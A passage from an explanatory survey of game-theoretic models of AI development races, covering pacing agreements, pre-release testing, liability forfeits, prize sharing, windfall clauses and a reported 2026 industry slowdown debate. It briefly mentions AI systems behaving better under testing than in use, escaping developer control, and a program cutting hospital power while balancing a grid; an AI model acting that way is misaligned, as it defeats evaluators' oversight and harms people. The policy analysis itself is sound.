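| 0.5 | 0 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | no limit | – |

The last column, which doesn't depend on the unit of time, compares the cheater's profit with what it would have earned by pacing. When the hazard is only slightly above the lower cutoff, a head start worth 10% of profit is enough to destroy the agreement. At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm wouldn't leave the threshold even if its rival never found out, because the extra growth wouldn't make up for the added danger to the firm itself.

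With a lag, racing together is also a Nash equilibrium at every level of hazard. When two firms start even, neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone, so neither has a reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest an evaluator working inside each company, such as METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. This would help only if the evaluator could tell the company's rival what it had seen. The case for openness may also be stronger than the model implies, since the model treats a hidden system as harmless until its release. A company could lose control of a system it had used only internally.

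The model also fixes top speed at 1 forever, whereas AI companies keep adding computing power. Gan (2026) shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* that if two countries agree to pause but their computing power keeps growing, a country that broke the agreement could advance faster the later it did so. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a paused leader if it broke the agreement at the start, but only 5.7 months if it did so two years later.

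The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter a secret advance. In the example, monitoring costs more than the pause is worth once the follower could catch up in under 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months. The exact figures depend on assumed national payoffs, but the cost of monitoring would plausibly rise during any pause in which the means of breaking it keep improving.

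### More firms and an uncertain hazard

The result applies to two firms, and a third could undo it. If the third firm always raced, it would soon be the most advanced, and the other two could not reduce the danger by pacing. Each would be in the same position as the firm that gets 0.256.

Gan estimates how much one company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by restraining itself in a race among three. If it cuts its capability research to the level that would be best for all three together, its rivals cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule holding all three to that level would lower the chance to 6%, so one company's restraint achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and the rivals respond only because the restrained company has changed their odds of winning.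 Companies that could make their own restraint conditional on others' might do better.

Both firms also know the hazard and where the safety threshold is. If they disagreed about the hazard, pacing could fail for the same reason that restraint can fail in the RAND model: a firm that estimated the hazard at 0.4 would race even if its rival estimated it at 0.9.

Pacing is also unlikely to be perfectly safe. Any hazard that remained on the threshold would raise the lower cutoff by the same amount. In the example with an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing stays better than racing only if the remaining hazard is below 0.4.

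The model also makes a more technical assumption that r exceeds α − β, meaning that firms discount the future faster than their profits would grow in an endless race without disasters. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year, the assumption would hold only if they discounted at more than 69% a year. The model therefore suits a mature industry better than a booming one, although booms do eventually end.

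### Whether the size of the catastrophe matters

Greater danger makes pacing easier to sustain in this model, whereas Tan concludes that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. The two models differ in several assumptions.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's choice | When to deploy, once and for all | How fast to develop, at any time |
| The rival's response to restraint | It accelerates anyway | It can see the restraint and match it |
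| The danger if both hold back | Not considered, because someone is about to deploy | None while both stay at or below the threshold |
| What the developer that is behind earns | Almost nothing | A smaller but continuing profit |

The comparison isn't quite direct, because Tan varies the loss from a catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh vary its likelihood and assume that a firm loses all its future profits if one occurs. They note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took society's losses into account.

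Suppose we extend their example by keeping the hazard at a constant 0.4, where pacing was impossible, and assuming that a disaster also costs each firm's owners an amount D that grows in line with profits. D lowers the value of racing below 0.417, while pacing is still worth 0.400 because it never leads to a disaster. Neither firm would want to start a race once D is more than a quarter of what a pacing firm is worth.

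If a firm's rival is level with it and will race no matter what the firm does, the same D does not restrain the firm, because D cancels out as it does in Tan's model.

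## Learning from tests and from a rival's release

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always know how dangerous their technology is. Real developers have to find out, either by testing a system before release or by observing what happens after one is released. Choi and colleagues model both kinds of learning. In their model, the firm responsible for a failed release and its rival both learn something valuable from it, provided both survive.

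### Testing before release

A single firm has a finished technology and two periods in which to sell it. With probability p the technology is safe and earns 1 in each period. Otherwise it causes a disaster in the period of its release, which costs the firm L, and the firm then withdraws it. The second period counts δ times as much as the first. Releasing at once is worth

(1 + δ)p − (1 − p)L.

The firm can instead spend the first period testing. The test never raises a false alarm, and it detects an unsafe technology with probability β, the test's accuracy. If the firm releases in the second period after a clean test, waiting is worth

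δ[p − (1 − p)(1 − β)L].

A clean test lowers the chance that the technology is unsafe from 1 − p to

(1 − p)(1 − β)/[1 − β(1 − p)].

Suppose a system has a 30% chance of being unsafe and a test catches 80% of unsafe systems. A clean result lowers that chance to about 8%. If the test caught only 40%, perhaps because the system behaved better under testing than in use, the chance after a clean result would be about 20%.

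With L = 3 and δ = 1, releasing at once is worth 0.50 and testing first is worth 0.52, so the firm slightly prefers to test. If the technology were less than 29% likely to be unsafe, the firm would release it without testing. If that probability were above 62.5%, the firm wouldn't release it even after a clean test.

The test affects the firm's decision only if

β > δ/(1 + δ),

which is one half when the two periods count equally. An early release risks the whole of L, but it earns 1 + δ if the technology is safe. A release after a clean test risks only (1 − β) as much for each unit of second-period profit. Testing therefore improves the ratio of risk to profit only if 1 − β is less than 1/(1 + δ), which is the same condition. A firm with a less accurate test ignores it and either releases at once or never does. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, the test has to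 catch more than 75% of unsafe systems, because a disaster that the test misses then falls in the period that counts three times as much.

The firm's willingness to release early depends on being able to withdraw the product. At a 30% risk, releasing at once is worth 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2, in the first period alone. Over two periods it is worth 0.5, because the firm learns whether its technology is safe and can avoid a second loss if it isn't. If the firm couldn't withdraw the product, an unsafe release would cause the loss in both periods, and releasing at once would be worth −0.4. Choi and colleagues point out that the information from a release would then have no value. The highest risk at which the firm would skip the test would also fall from 29% to about 16%.

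Fisher's planner gained by waiting because nobody could undo the dam. Here, a firm that can undo its choice may learn more by acting.

### Whether a delay brings any evidence

Two models of how fast a whole economy should adopt AI lead to very different recommendations, largely because their assumptions about where evidence comes from differ.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning about the danger comes with time. A new technology may or may not be heading for a disaster. If it is, the disaster arrives at a constant hazard rate, however few industries use the technology, so each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming. In their example, that chance starts at 20% and the hazard rate is 5% a year. The chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

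An industry should adopt the technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from a disaster. That loss is proportional to the chance that the industry will be unable to switch back. If every industry could switch back immediately, the loss would be zero and they should all adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive. In the example, half of the industries can't switch back, and the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology's output grows at 2.6% a year. If it grows at 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology also does more damage.

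The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and examines the opposite case, in which harm shows up only through use. In his model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so a planner who forbids adoption learns nothing from the delay.

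Suppose, to match the single firm's example, that adoption brings a net gain of 1 per period if the technology is harmless and a net loss of 3 if it is harmful. The planner weighs two periods equally. If adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully as long as the chance of harm is below 40%, although a single period would justify it only below 25%. If adoption is permanent, a cautious start can be better. With a 20% chance of harm, the planner should begin with about two thirds of the economy, which gives a good chance of discovering the harm while limiting how much of it becomes permanent. (The manuscript's printed solutions contain algebraic slips, so these figures come from maximizing its payoffs directly.)

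The value of a pause depends on the kind of fault that worries developers. If laboratory tests can reveal the fault, developers can find it during the pause. If the fault appears only when millions of people use the system, a pause just postpones its discovery, unless developers find a way to release the system on a small scale first.

### Releasing early to beat a rival

Choi and colleagues next add a second firm. The two firms' technologies may share flaws, since many AI systems build on similar foundations. The correlation ρ is 0 if the technologies' risks are unrelated and 1 if the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is p² + ρp(1 − p).

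If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it keeps a share k of the market when the other firm enters. Firms that enter together split the market and any profit or loss equally. Each firm sees how its rival's release turns out, but not its rival's test results.

A firm's incentive to release early depends on what it expects its rival to do. The *preemption incentive* is what the firm gains by releasing in the first period if the rival waits. The *fear-of-missing-out incentive* is what the firm gains by releasing in the first period if the rival does too.

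With perfect tests (β = 1), nobody needs a release in order to learn. Let E be the value of releasing in the first period considered by itself, which is p − (1 − p)L. The preemption gain, G, is the extra second-period profit from having been first:

G = δ(k − ½)[p² + ρp(1 − p)].

It depends on the chance that both technologies are safe, because otherwise the firms do not compete for the market. The preemption incentive is E + G. The fear-of-missing-out incentive is E/2 + G, because two firms that release together share the first-period loss.

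In each row below, the technology has a 30% chance of being unsafe, L is 3 and δ is 1, so E is −0.2.

| First mover's share, k | Correlation, ρ | Preemption gain, G | Incentive if the rival waits | Incentive if the rival releases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.038 | 0.138 | Both release early |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.196 | −0.004 | 0.096 | Both release early or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.049 | −0.151 | −0.051 | Both wait |

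In the first row, releasing early is each firm's best choice whatever the rival does. Each firm gets 0.30, although each would have got 0.40 if both had tested first, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The second row is a coordination game. The rows differ because the correlation raises the chance that both products are safe from 49% to 59.5%, which makes a contest for customers more likely.

The potential loss, L, affects E but not G. If L were 4 instead of 3, E would be −0.5 and both firms would wait in all three rows. A larger potential loss restrains these firms but not Tan's developers, because here a firm that waits loses nothing when its rival fails.

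The fear of missing out outweighs the wish to preempt here only because the two firms share the first-period loss. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty product, which does less harm if it has half as many customers, but much less so for a system that could escape its developer's control, because a single copy might do all the damage.

### Waiting for the rival to find out

When tests are imperfect, a firm can also learn from its rival's release. Suppose again that a technology has a 30% chance of being unsafe and a test catches 80% of unsafe systems, with a correlation of 0.5. After a clean test, the firm puts the chance of danger at 8%. That estimate drops to about 3% if its rival has released safely and rises to 27% if the rival's release has failed. With L = 3, the firm breaks even at 25%, so after a rival's failure it abandons its own release despite the clean test.

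Companies seem to learn from rivals in this way. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) cites a study by Krieger (2021) of drug companies that saw a rival leave a research race. Companies working with technology similar to the rival's became more likely to drop their own projects, even though they faced less competition.

This kind of learning can make firms wait too long. Suppose the two technologies are perfectly correlated, the test's accuracy is 80%, the first mover keeps 60% of the market, L is 3 and δ is 1. An early release maximizes the firms' joint profit as long as the chance of danger is below 34.2%. But both firms release early only when that chance is below 28.6%. Between 28.6% and 30.9%, one releases early and the other watches. Above 30.9%, neither releases early, because each would rather watch the other.

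For example, suppose the chance of danger is 32%. If both firms wait and test, each has an expected payoff of 0.17. If one releases early, its expected payoff is 0.13 and that of the firm that watches is 0.27. The early release raises their combined payoff from 0.33 to 0.40, but most of the benefit goes to the firm that watches, so neither firm volunteers to release first.

Once the test catches more than about 91% of unsafe systems, the firms learn little from an early release that they couldn't learn safely, and competition can push them to release too soon instead of too late. When it catches 95%, both firms release early if the chance of danger is between 27.0% and 27.8%, although they would earn more by waiting. The range is narrow because the first mover's advantage is small in this example.

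Apart from wanting to learn, a firm may also wait because a rival that releases first and fails will leave the market. Choi and colleagues find that this prospect can keep both firms waiting, even if their risks are unrelated, when the chance of failure is above one half and being first brings little advantage.

This waiting lowers the firms' profits, but it may still benefit society, because the firms bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Suppose, in the example with a 32% chance of danger, that consumers gain as much from a safe product as a monopolist would. An early release is then good for society only if the harm from a disaster is less than about 6.6 times the monopolist's profit per period. If the harm is greater, society is better off when the firms are reluctant to go first.

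### When firms keep their test results to themselves

Firms could learn from each other without releasing a product if they published their test results. Bobtcheff and colleagues study whether publishing helps when the winner takes everything.

In the model, several firms consider the same project, which is either good for all of them or bad for all. The first to invest pays a cost, and earns 1 if the project is good. Each firm runs its own continuing test, which may reveal that the project is bad but can never prove it good. In this example, the cost is 0.7, the project initially has a 50% chance of being good, and each test exposes a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year.

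If two firms immediately publish any bad result, both are ready to invest after 0.53 years. If they keep bad results secret, neither invests before 1.06 years. A firm that sees no investment by its rival can't tell whether the rival is still testing or has given up. Being the first to invest is therefore a bad sign, a problem known as the *winner's curse*, so each firm waits longer to be surer of its own results.

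Publishing test results doesn't make bad investments rarer. Competition drives firms to invest as soon as they expect to break even, which happens when the project is 70% likely to be good. So 30% of investments go to bad projects whether results are public or secret, and a bad project has a 43% chance of receiving investment. Firms that share their results learn faster, but they also invest earlier, which cancels the whole benefit. A planner who worried about failures more than the firms did would prefer secrecy, because the same mistakes would happen later.

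The result depends on the firms being identical and the winner taking everything. If the second firm also earns something from a good project, the firms keep some of the benefit of learning, and more disclosure can make them better off. But for developers in a close race for a single prize, sharing safety results may do little good unless something also keeps them from deploying sooner because they are more confident.

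### When the observer doesn't survive

In Choi and colleagues' model, a firm that watches its rival fail learns from the failure without losing anything. But if the failure ruins both firms, the lesson comes too late to use. To work out the consequences, we can change one assumption in the example with perfectly correlated technologies and a 32% chance of danger: each firm now loses the full amount D in any disaster, whoever caused it.

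| One firm's expected payoff | A disaster costs 3, paid by whoever releases | It costs each firm 3 | It costs each firm 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait and test | 0.17 | −0.01 | −0.35 |
| The firm releases early, the rival waits | 0.13 | 0.13 | −0.83 |
| The firm waits, the rival releases early | 0.27 | −0.69 | −1.65 |
| Both release early | 0.20 | −0.28 | −1.24 |

Whatever the rival does, waiting is better with the first column of payoffs, which leads to too much waiting, and releasing early is better with the second, which leads to a race. A firm that waits and watches its rival's release gains in the first column but expects to lose 0.69 in the second, so there it would rather release too and compete for an equal share of the market.

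When D is 6, the firms are in a coordination game. Each prefers to wait if the other waits, because testing prevents many of the disasters that an early release would cause. But if the rival releases early, joining it is better by 0.41, the same amount as when D was 3. This is the cancellation effect again. (The firms expect to lose even if they both wait, because each will release in the second period if its own test is clean.)

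Some failures of a dangerous technology would not be fatal to everyone, so a developer might still hope to learn from a rival's smaller accidents. Suppose D is again 3, and only some disasters ruin both firms while the rest harm only the firms that released. Watching a rival's early release is then better than joining it only if fewer than 15% of disasters would ruin both firms. The threshold would be higher if second place were worth more, but even a modest chance of shared ruin can remove the reason to let a rival go first.

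Waiting can still be worthwhile if developers learn from research instead of from accidents. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that gain knowledge at random times until the game ends. At each point, a state can deploy the most powerful version of the technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deployment is completely safe at the highest level of knowledge, but a disaster at any earlier stage ends the game for both states.

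The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e again measures the hostility between the two. Suppose the states are level, one step short of full mastery. If both wait, each will lose half the time, which costs e/2 on average. Deploying the weaker version now has a chance a of settling the contest at once, including a chance d of doing so through a disaster. A state gains ae/2 by trying it and loses d, so both are willing to wait if

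d ≥ ae/2.

For example, if the weaker version settles the contest half the time and causes a disaster 5% of the time, two evenly matched states can wait for full mastery as long as their hostility, e, is at most 0.2. Above that, each would rather risk a disaster than accept an even chance of losing.

Disasters hurt both states, and if a state wins by deploying first, its rival can no longer cause one. A state that expects its rival to take risks therefore has an extra reason to deploy first. This reason disappears when Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume that a disaster mainly harms the state responsible, but competition for the prize still leads states to cut corners.

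Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also find that progress in safety can lead states to deploy sooner. In one example, e is 0.3 and one state is a step ahead of the other. If the most powerful version that each can build has a 21% chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while the gap remains. If researchers reduce that chance to 16%, both states deploy their most powerful versions immediately, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%. They therefore suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back small safety improvements until they have made much larger ones.

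## Rules and contracts that change the payoff to waiting

A small safety improvement can speed up a race because it leaves the reward for coming first unchanged. Governments or the developers themselves could instead change what the leader and the follower receive. Tan proposes charging the leader for a dangerous deployment and giving the follower part of the prize.

### A charge that only the leader pays

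The loss D cancels out of the comparison between leading and following because both developers bear it, but a charge on the leader alone does not. Suppose the leader forfeits an amount X if its deployment causes a catastrophe. In the running example, with p = 0.9 and V = 50, leading is worth −65 − 0.1X and following is still worth −100. A forfeit of 350 makes the two payoffs equal, so a developer no longer gains by deploying before its rival.

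In general, the forfeit has to be (pV − I)/(1 − p). This formula doesn't include D, so 350 is enough even if the catastrophe is ten times as large. A smaller forfeit is enough if the developer isn't certain that its rival will deploy, such as 250 if it thinks the rival is 90% likely to.

A larger prize requires a larger forfeit. The second column below gives the smallest prize for which leading is better than following when p is 0.9. The other two columns apply to the earlier race, in which the prize is 50 and safety improves with research time.

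| Forfeit after a catastrophe | Smallest prize worth racing for | First deployment | Chance of ruin at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 0.45 years | 80% |
| 350 | 50 | 4.6 years | 10% |
| 1000 (equal to D) | 122.2 | 6.5 years | 3.8% |
| 2000 (equal to 2D) | 233.3 | 7.9 years | 2.0% |

A forfeit equal to D closes the suicide region, because developers then race only for prizes that would repay the leader's risk before any forfeit. Tan recommends 2D, which raises the preemption threshold all the way to the planner's. (The leader itself would also count the forfeit as a loss. By that measure the region never closes, since the forfeit raises the preemption and break-even thresholds equally. But whoever receives the money gains what the leader loses.)

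Even with a forfeit of 2D, developers deploy almost five years before the planner's best date of 12.7 years, because they still undercut each other until leading is worth no more than following. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, also finds that a penalty delays release too little, in a model where a faulty product harms society instead of the rival firm. A tax equal to the harm delays release from 0.38 to 0.78 on the model's time scale, but the best date for society is 2.64.

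A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival is also harder to deter. If it rates its own safety at 0.9 and the rival's at 0.8, the forfeit has to be 1350. In this case the forfeit grows with D, reaching 10,350 when D = 10,000.

### Collecting the money

A forfeit of 2000 is 40 times the prize, and Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. A fine due after a catastrophe also does little to deter a developer that the catastrophe would ruin. If the leader could pay after only one catastrophe in five, the forfeit in the running example would have to rise from 350 to 1750.

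Tan's solution is to have the developer put the money in escrow with an independent custodian, or in a catastrophe bond, before deploying. The developer would lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. Tan's formula doesn't match this description, because in the formula the developer forfeits the money only after a catastrophe. If the leader is certain to lose the money by deploying without a certificate, 35 is enough to remove the incentive to preempt, and 200 has the same effect as a forfeit of 2D. A developer competing for a prize of 50 might be able to raise 35.

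A developer with a certificate pays nothing and can race as before, so the scheme depends mostly on how safe the certifier requires a system to be. Losing the collateral is the penalty for ignoring that requirement. Somebody must also be able to keep the forfeited collateral. A national regulator could keep a company's, but the players in Tan's model are sovereign states, and it's hard to see whom the United States and China would both trust with the money.

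Ordinary liability is better suited to disasters small enough for the company and the courts to survive. Tan argues that it would also make the largest disasters less likely, because the same faults cause both kinds and a developer can't tell beforehand which kind it risks. This is true only to the extent that the faults are the same. A company could learn to prevent the accidents it would have to pay for without getting better at preventing one that would leave nobody to collect damages.

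### Sharing the prize

Giving the follower a larger share, S, raises the preemption threshold but leaves the planner's threshold where it was. Tan finds the share at which the two are equal:

I/((1 − 2S)p) = (I + 2(1 − p)D)/p

1 − 2S = I/(I + 2(1 − p)D)

S* = (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D).

In the running example, S* is 100/210, or about 0.476. At this share, the preemption threshold, the planner's threshold and the leader's break-even threshold are all 233.3. The three must be equal here. The two developers' payoffs are equal at the preemption threshold and add up to zero at the planner's threshold, so when those thresholds are the same, each payoff is zero and the leader breaks even.

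Tan concludes that the share should depend on how severe the risk is, but the dependence is slight when the catastrophe is large. Multiplying D by ten raises S* only from 0.476 to 0.498, and S* never exceeds one half, whereas a forfeit of 2D grows in proportion to D. Since nobody knows D, a share that is nearly right for any large value of it has a big advantage over the forfeit.

A share of 39% is enough for a prize of 50 at p = 0.9, but the deployment date is very sensitive to the share. When safety improves with time, a share of 30% delays the first deployment to 1.4 years, and 39% delays it to 4.8 years. At 40% or more, each developer would rather let the other pay to deploy. Tan regards too large a share as a useful margin of safety, because the loss from delay is limited, while the loss from ruin may not be.

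Splitting the cost equally as well as the prize would avoid this problem. Each developer would then receive half of the joint payoff no matter who deployed, so both would want to deploy on the planner's best date.

### Whether the winner would pay

A *windfall clause*, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a commitment by AI developers to give away much of any extremely large profit. Donating the money to good causes would make leading less attractive, but paying it to the losing developer would be a stronger deterrent because it would also make following more attractive. If neither developer cared about the causes, the winner in the running example would have to donate 78% of the prize to match the effect of paying its rival 39%.

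Developers might care about windfall clauses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a clause requiring the winner to give away a fraction τ of the prize to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety for speed. Let d measure how bad a donation is, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the teams' enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). If d is below 1, this reduces their enmity and gives them less reason to cut corners.

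Suppose two evenly matched teams know each other's capabilities and would find losing as bad as a disaster. With μ = 1 and no clause, the average chance of disaster is 67%. If each team promises half of the prize and d is 0.2, the chance falls to 45%, and a team's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36. If each promises all of it, winning is no better than losing, and both choose complete safety. By the formulas of Bova and colleagues, promising the whole prize is better for the teams than having no clause if d is below 0.83. In a less dangerous race, with μ = 2, an enmity of 0.5 and a 23% chance of disaster, the limit is 0.42. Developers therefore have more to gain from a clause when the race is more dangerous.

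A developer might still hope to benefit from a safer race without signing. Bova and colleagues suggest an *assurance contract*, which takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can benefit by staying out.

They also ask whether a team would want to leave the agreement after learning that it was ahead. Usually it wouldn't, because the clause lets the leader be careful without losing to a reckless rival. A leader that would otherwise have to accept a 50% chance of disaster gains from a suitable clause if d is at most 0.67. Only a leader far enough ahead to be completely safe without the clause has nothing to gain from it.

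Bova and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the promise is credible, but that evidence covers only the period before somebody wins. A developer that has deployed safely is better off keeping the money and, as they acknowledge, may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Its promise then has the same weakness as the chain store's threat of a price war. In the running example, a promise to share 47.6% of a prize of 50 stops the race only if both developers are at least 82% sure that the winner would pay. The clause is most needed when the winner would take everything, but it is also least believable then, because such a winner would be the hardest to hold to its promise.

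### Compulsory waiting periods

Qi argues that a government order for developers to wait would backfire. In Qi's model, two firms' products improve with development time, and the first to release gets 70% of the market. Without regulation, release comes at time 0.38, when quality is 32% of its maximum. Under the proposed rule, a firm has to announce that its product is finished and then wait while a regulator reviews it. Development stops at the announcement, as a drug company can't reformulate a drug during its review.

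According to Qi, the firms would respond to a waiting period by announcing earlier by exactly its length. With a waiting period of 0.19, they would still release at 0.38, but quality would be only 17%.

This doesn't follow from Qi's own payoffs. If both firms must wait equally long, the rule postpones the leader's and the follower's income by the same amount. Discounting shrinks both by the same factor, so the date at which leading and following are equally good doesn't move. The firms would still announce at 0.38 and release at 0.57, so the rule would waste time without changing the product.

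Qi's result would hold for a firm with a fixed release date. For example, a firm that had to beat a foreign competitor outside the regulator's jurisdiction would have to stop development early to get through the review in time.

Qi says that the rule would improve quality if firms could keep working during the wait. The same reasoning makes this doubtful too, at least for short waits, because firms could announce before they had finished, keep working and release on the original date. A wait has to be longer than the race to make a difference. In the running example, where the race ends after about five months, a compulsory one-year wait with continued research would lower the chance of ruin at deployment from 80% to 61%.

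Qi's preferred rule is a minimum standard, which prohibits release below a certain quality. Neither firm can undercut the other by releasing below the standard, so a regulator that set it correctly could bring about the best release date. Amodei has proposed something similar for the most advanced AI models, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. However, quality is hard to measure. Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly missed its deadlines for the technical standards under its AI Act, and that a standard nobody can define precisely may amount to a delay. Firms can also release first in countries without the rule.

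### Inspection and promises of caution

Certificates, collateral and minimum standards all need inspectors who can see what a developer is doing. Tan recommends combining inspection with prize sharing, because inspection might provoke a developer that is behind into deploying early.

The danger arises only if losing is very bad for the laggard. Suppose the laggard could deploy now at p = 0.8 and the leader is about to deploy at 0.9. With D = 1000, deploying is worth −170 to the laggard and following is worth −100, so it should let the leader go first. It would deploy only if a safe victory by the leader would lower its payoff by more than about 78, for example through lost independence. Sharing the prize helps by making defeat less bad.

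A single developer can also try to change its rival's behavior by promising to be careful. In the five-month race, two identical developers each expect to lose about 780. If one of them can make a binding promise not to deploy for five years, the other no longer has to hurry and does best by deploying just before the five years are up, when the chance of ruin is 8%. The developer that made the promise then expects to lose about 64. It loses nothing by giving up the prize, because competition had already made leading no better than following.

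This works only if there is a single rival and that rival believes the promise. With three developers, the other two would still race each other, which may be one reason Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

A government's caution might be more believable. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a publicly funded project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private competitors to be more careful too.

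### Warning shots

Tan predicts that a *warning shot*, meaning a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race by itself, though many people expect an AI equivalent of Chernobyl to make developers more cautious. Tan's examples include a trading system that sets off a financial crash and a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid. Such a disaster would convince developers that D was larger than they had thought, but D cancels. It would slow the race only if it led governments to impose liability or prize sharing.

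The prediction is correct if the rival is certain to deploy. If an accident raises a developer's estimate of D from 1,000 to 10,000, the gain from leading stays at 35. The accident would probably also lower the developer's estimate of p, but even if p fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the gain would still be 25.

Tan's prediction holds only if the developer is almost certain that its rival will deploy even after the accident. The higher estimate of D raises the cutoff for deploying first from 65% to 96.5%, so a developer that thought its rival was 80% likely to deploy would have deployed before the accident but would hold back after it. The rival has presumably seen the same accident, which gives the developer a reason to lower its 80% estimate too.

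The effect of a warning shot also depends on whose system failed. Tan points out that a warning shot speeds up developers that think they are safer than their rivals, because a larger D increases the saviour premium. But an accident in a developer's own laboratory can slow that developer down. If the accident lowers the developer's estimate of its own safety from 0.9 to 0.85 and the rival stays at 0.9, letting the rival lead becomes better by 17.5.

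### The 2026 debate about slowing down together

A joint slowdown was still a hypothetical question when Hassabis and Amodei spoke at Davos in January 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison counts 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, but wanted the tools to be available if one ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

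Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) said that no lab could risk slowing down alone. That is also true in a coordination game, where companies would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would also need penalties for not slowing down.

Some of the proposals that followed relied on trust. In early September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies not to wait for governments and to negotiate a joint pacing framework that outsiders could verify. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards in place.

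On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Growing concern about AI systems escaping human control had prompted the discussion. This is some evidence against Tan's view of warning shots, although agreeing that everyone should slow down is much easier for a company than slowing down.

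Critics suspected the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that an endless and very expensive race was becoming hard to sell to investors. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related fear that government intervention would mainly protect the established companies and their profits.

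The models partly support this suspicion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that development is free, so firms in its model gain by slowing down only if there is a real danger to avoid. Actual companies spend billions on development, so an agreement to spend less could benefit them even if the danger were imaginary. Their enthusiasm for such an agreement is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous they think the technology is. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues in UChicago News that a company may support rules for the whole industry because they relieve the pressure on it to keep up. But a rule can serve a company's interests and still reduce the risk. One way to tell a safety rule from a cartel is to check whether the limits loosen as safety improves and whether a new company that meets the same standard can enter.

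American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. In his essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. On September 18, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which gives customers less for their money. The complaint is based on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

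The plaintiffs object to what the complaint calls "collective restraint", as Huamani reports, and not to a company slowing down by itself. This is awkward for the companies because a developer usually benefits from slowing down only if its rivals see this and do the same. A public promise of caution is useful to the extent that rivals respond to it, but the plaintiffs present that response as evidence of an illegal agreement.

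A law that applied to every company would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would not need to agree with one another. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for such legislation and listed steps Anthropic had already taken toward them voluntarily. An American law would still not bind developers in other countries, who could keep racing.
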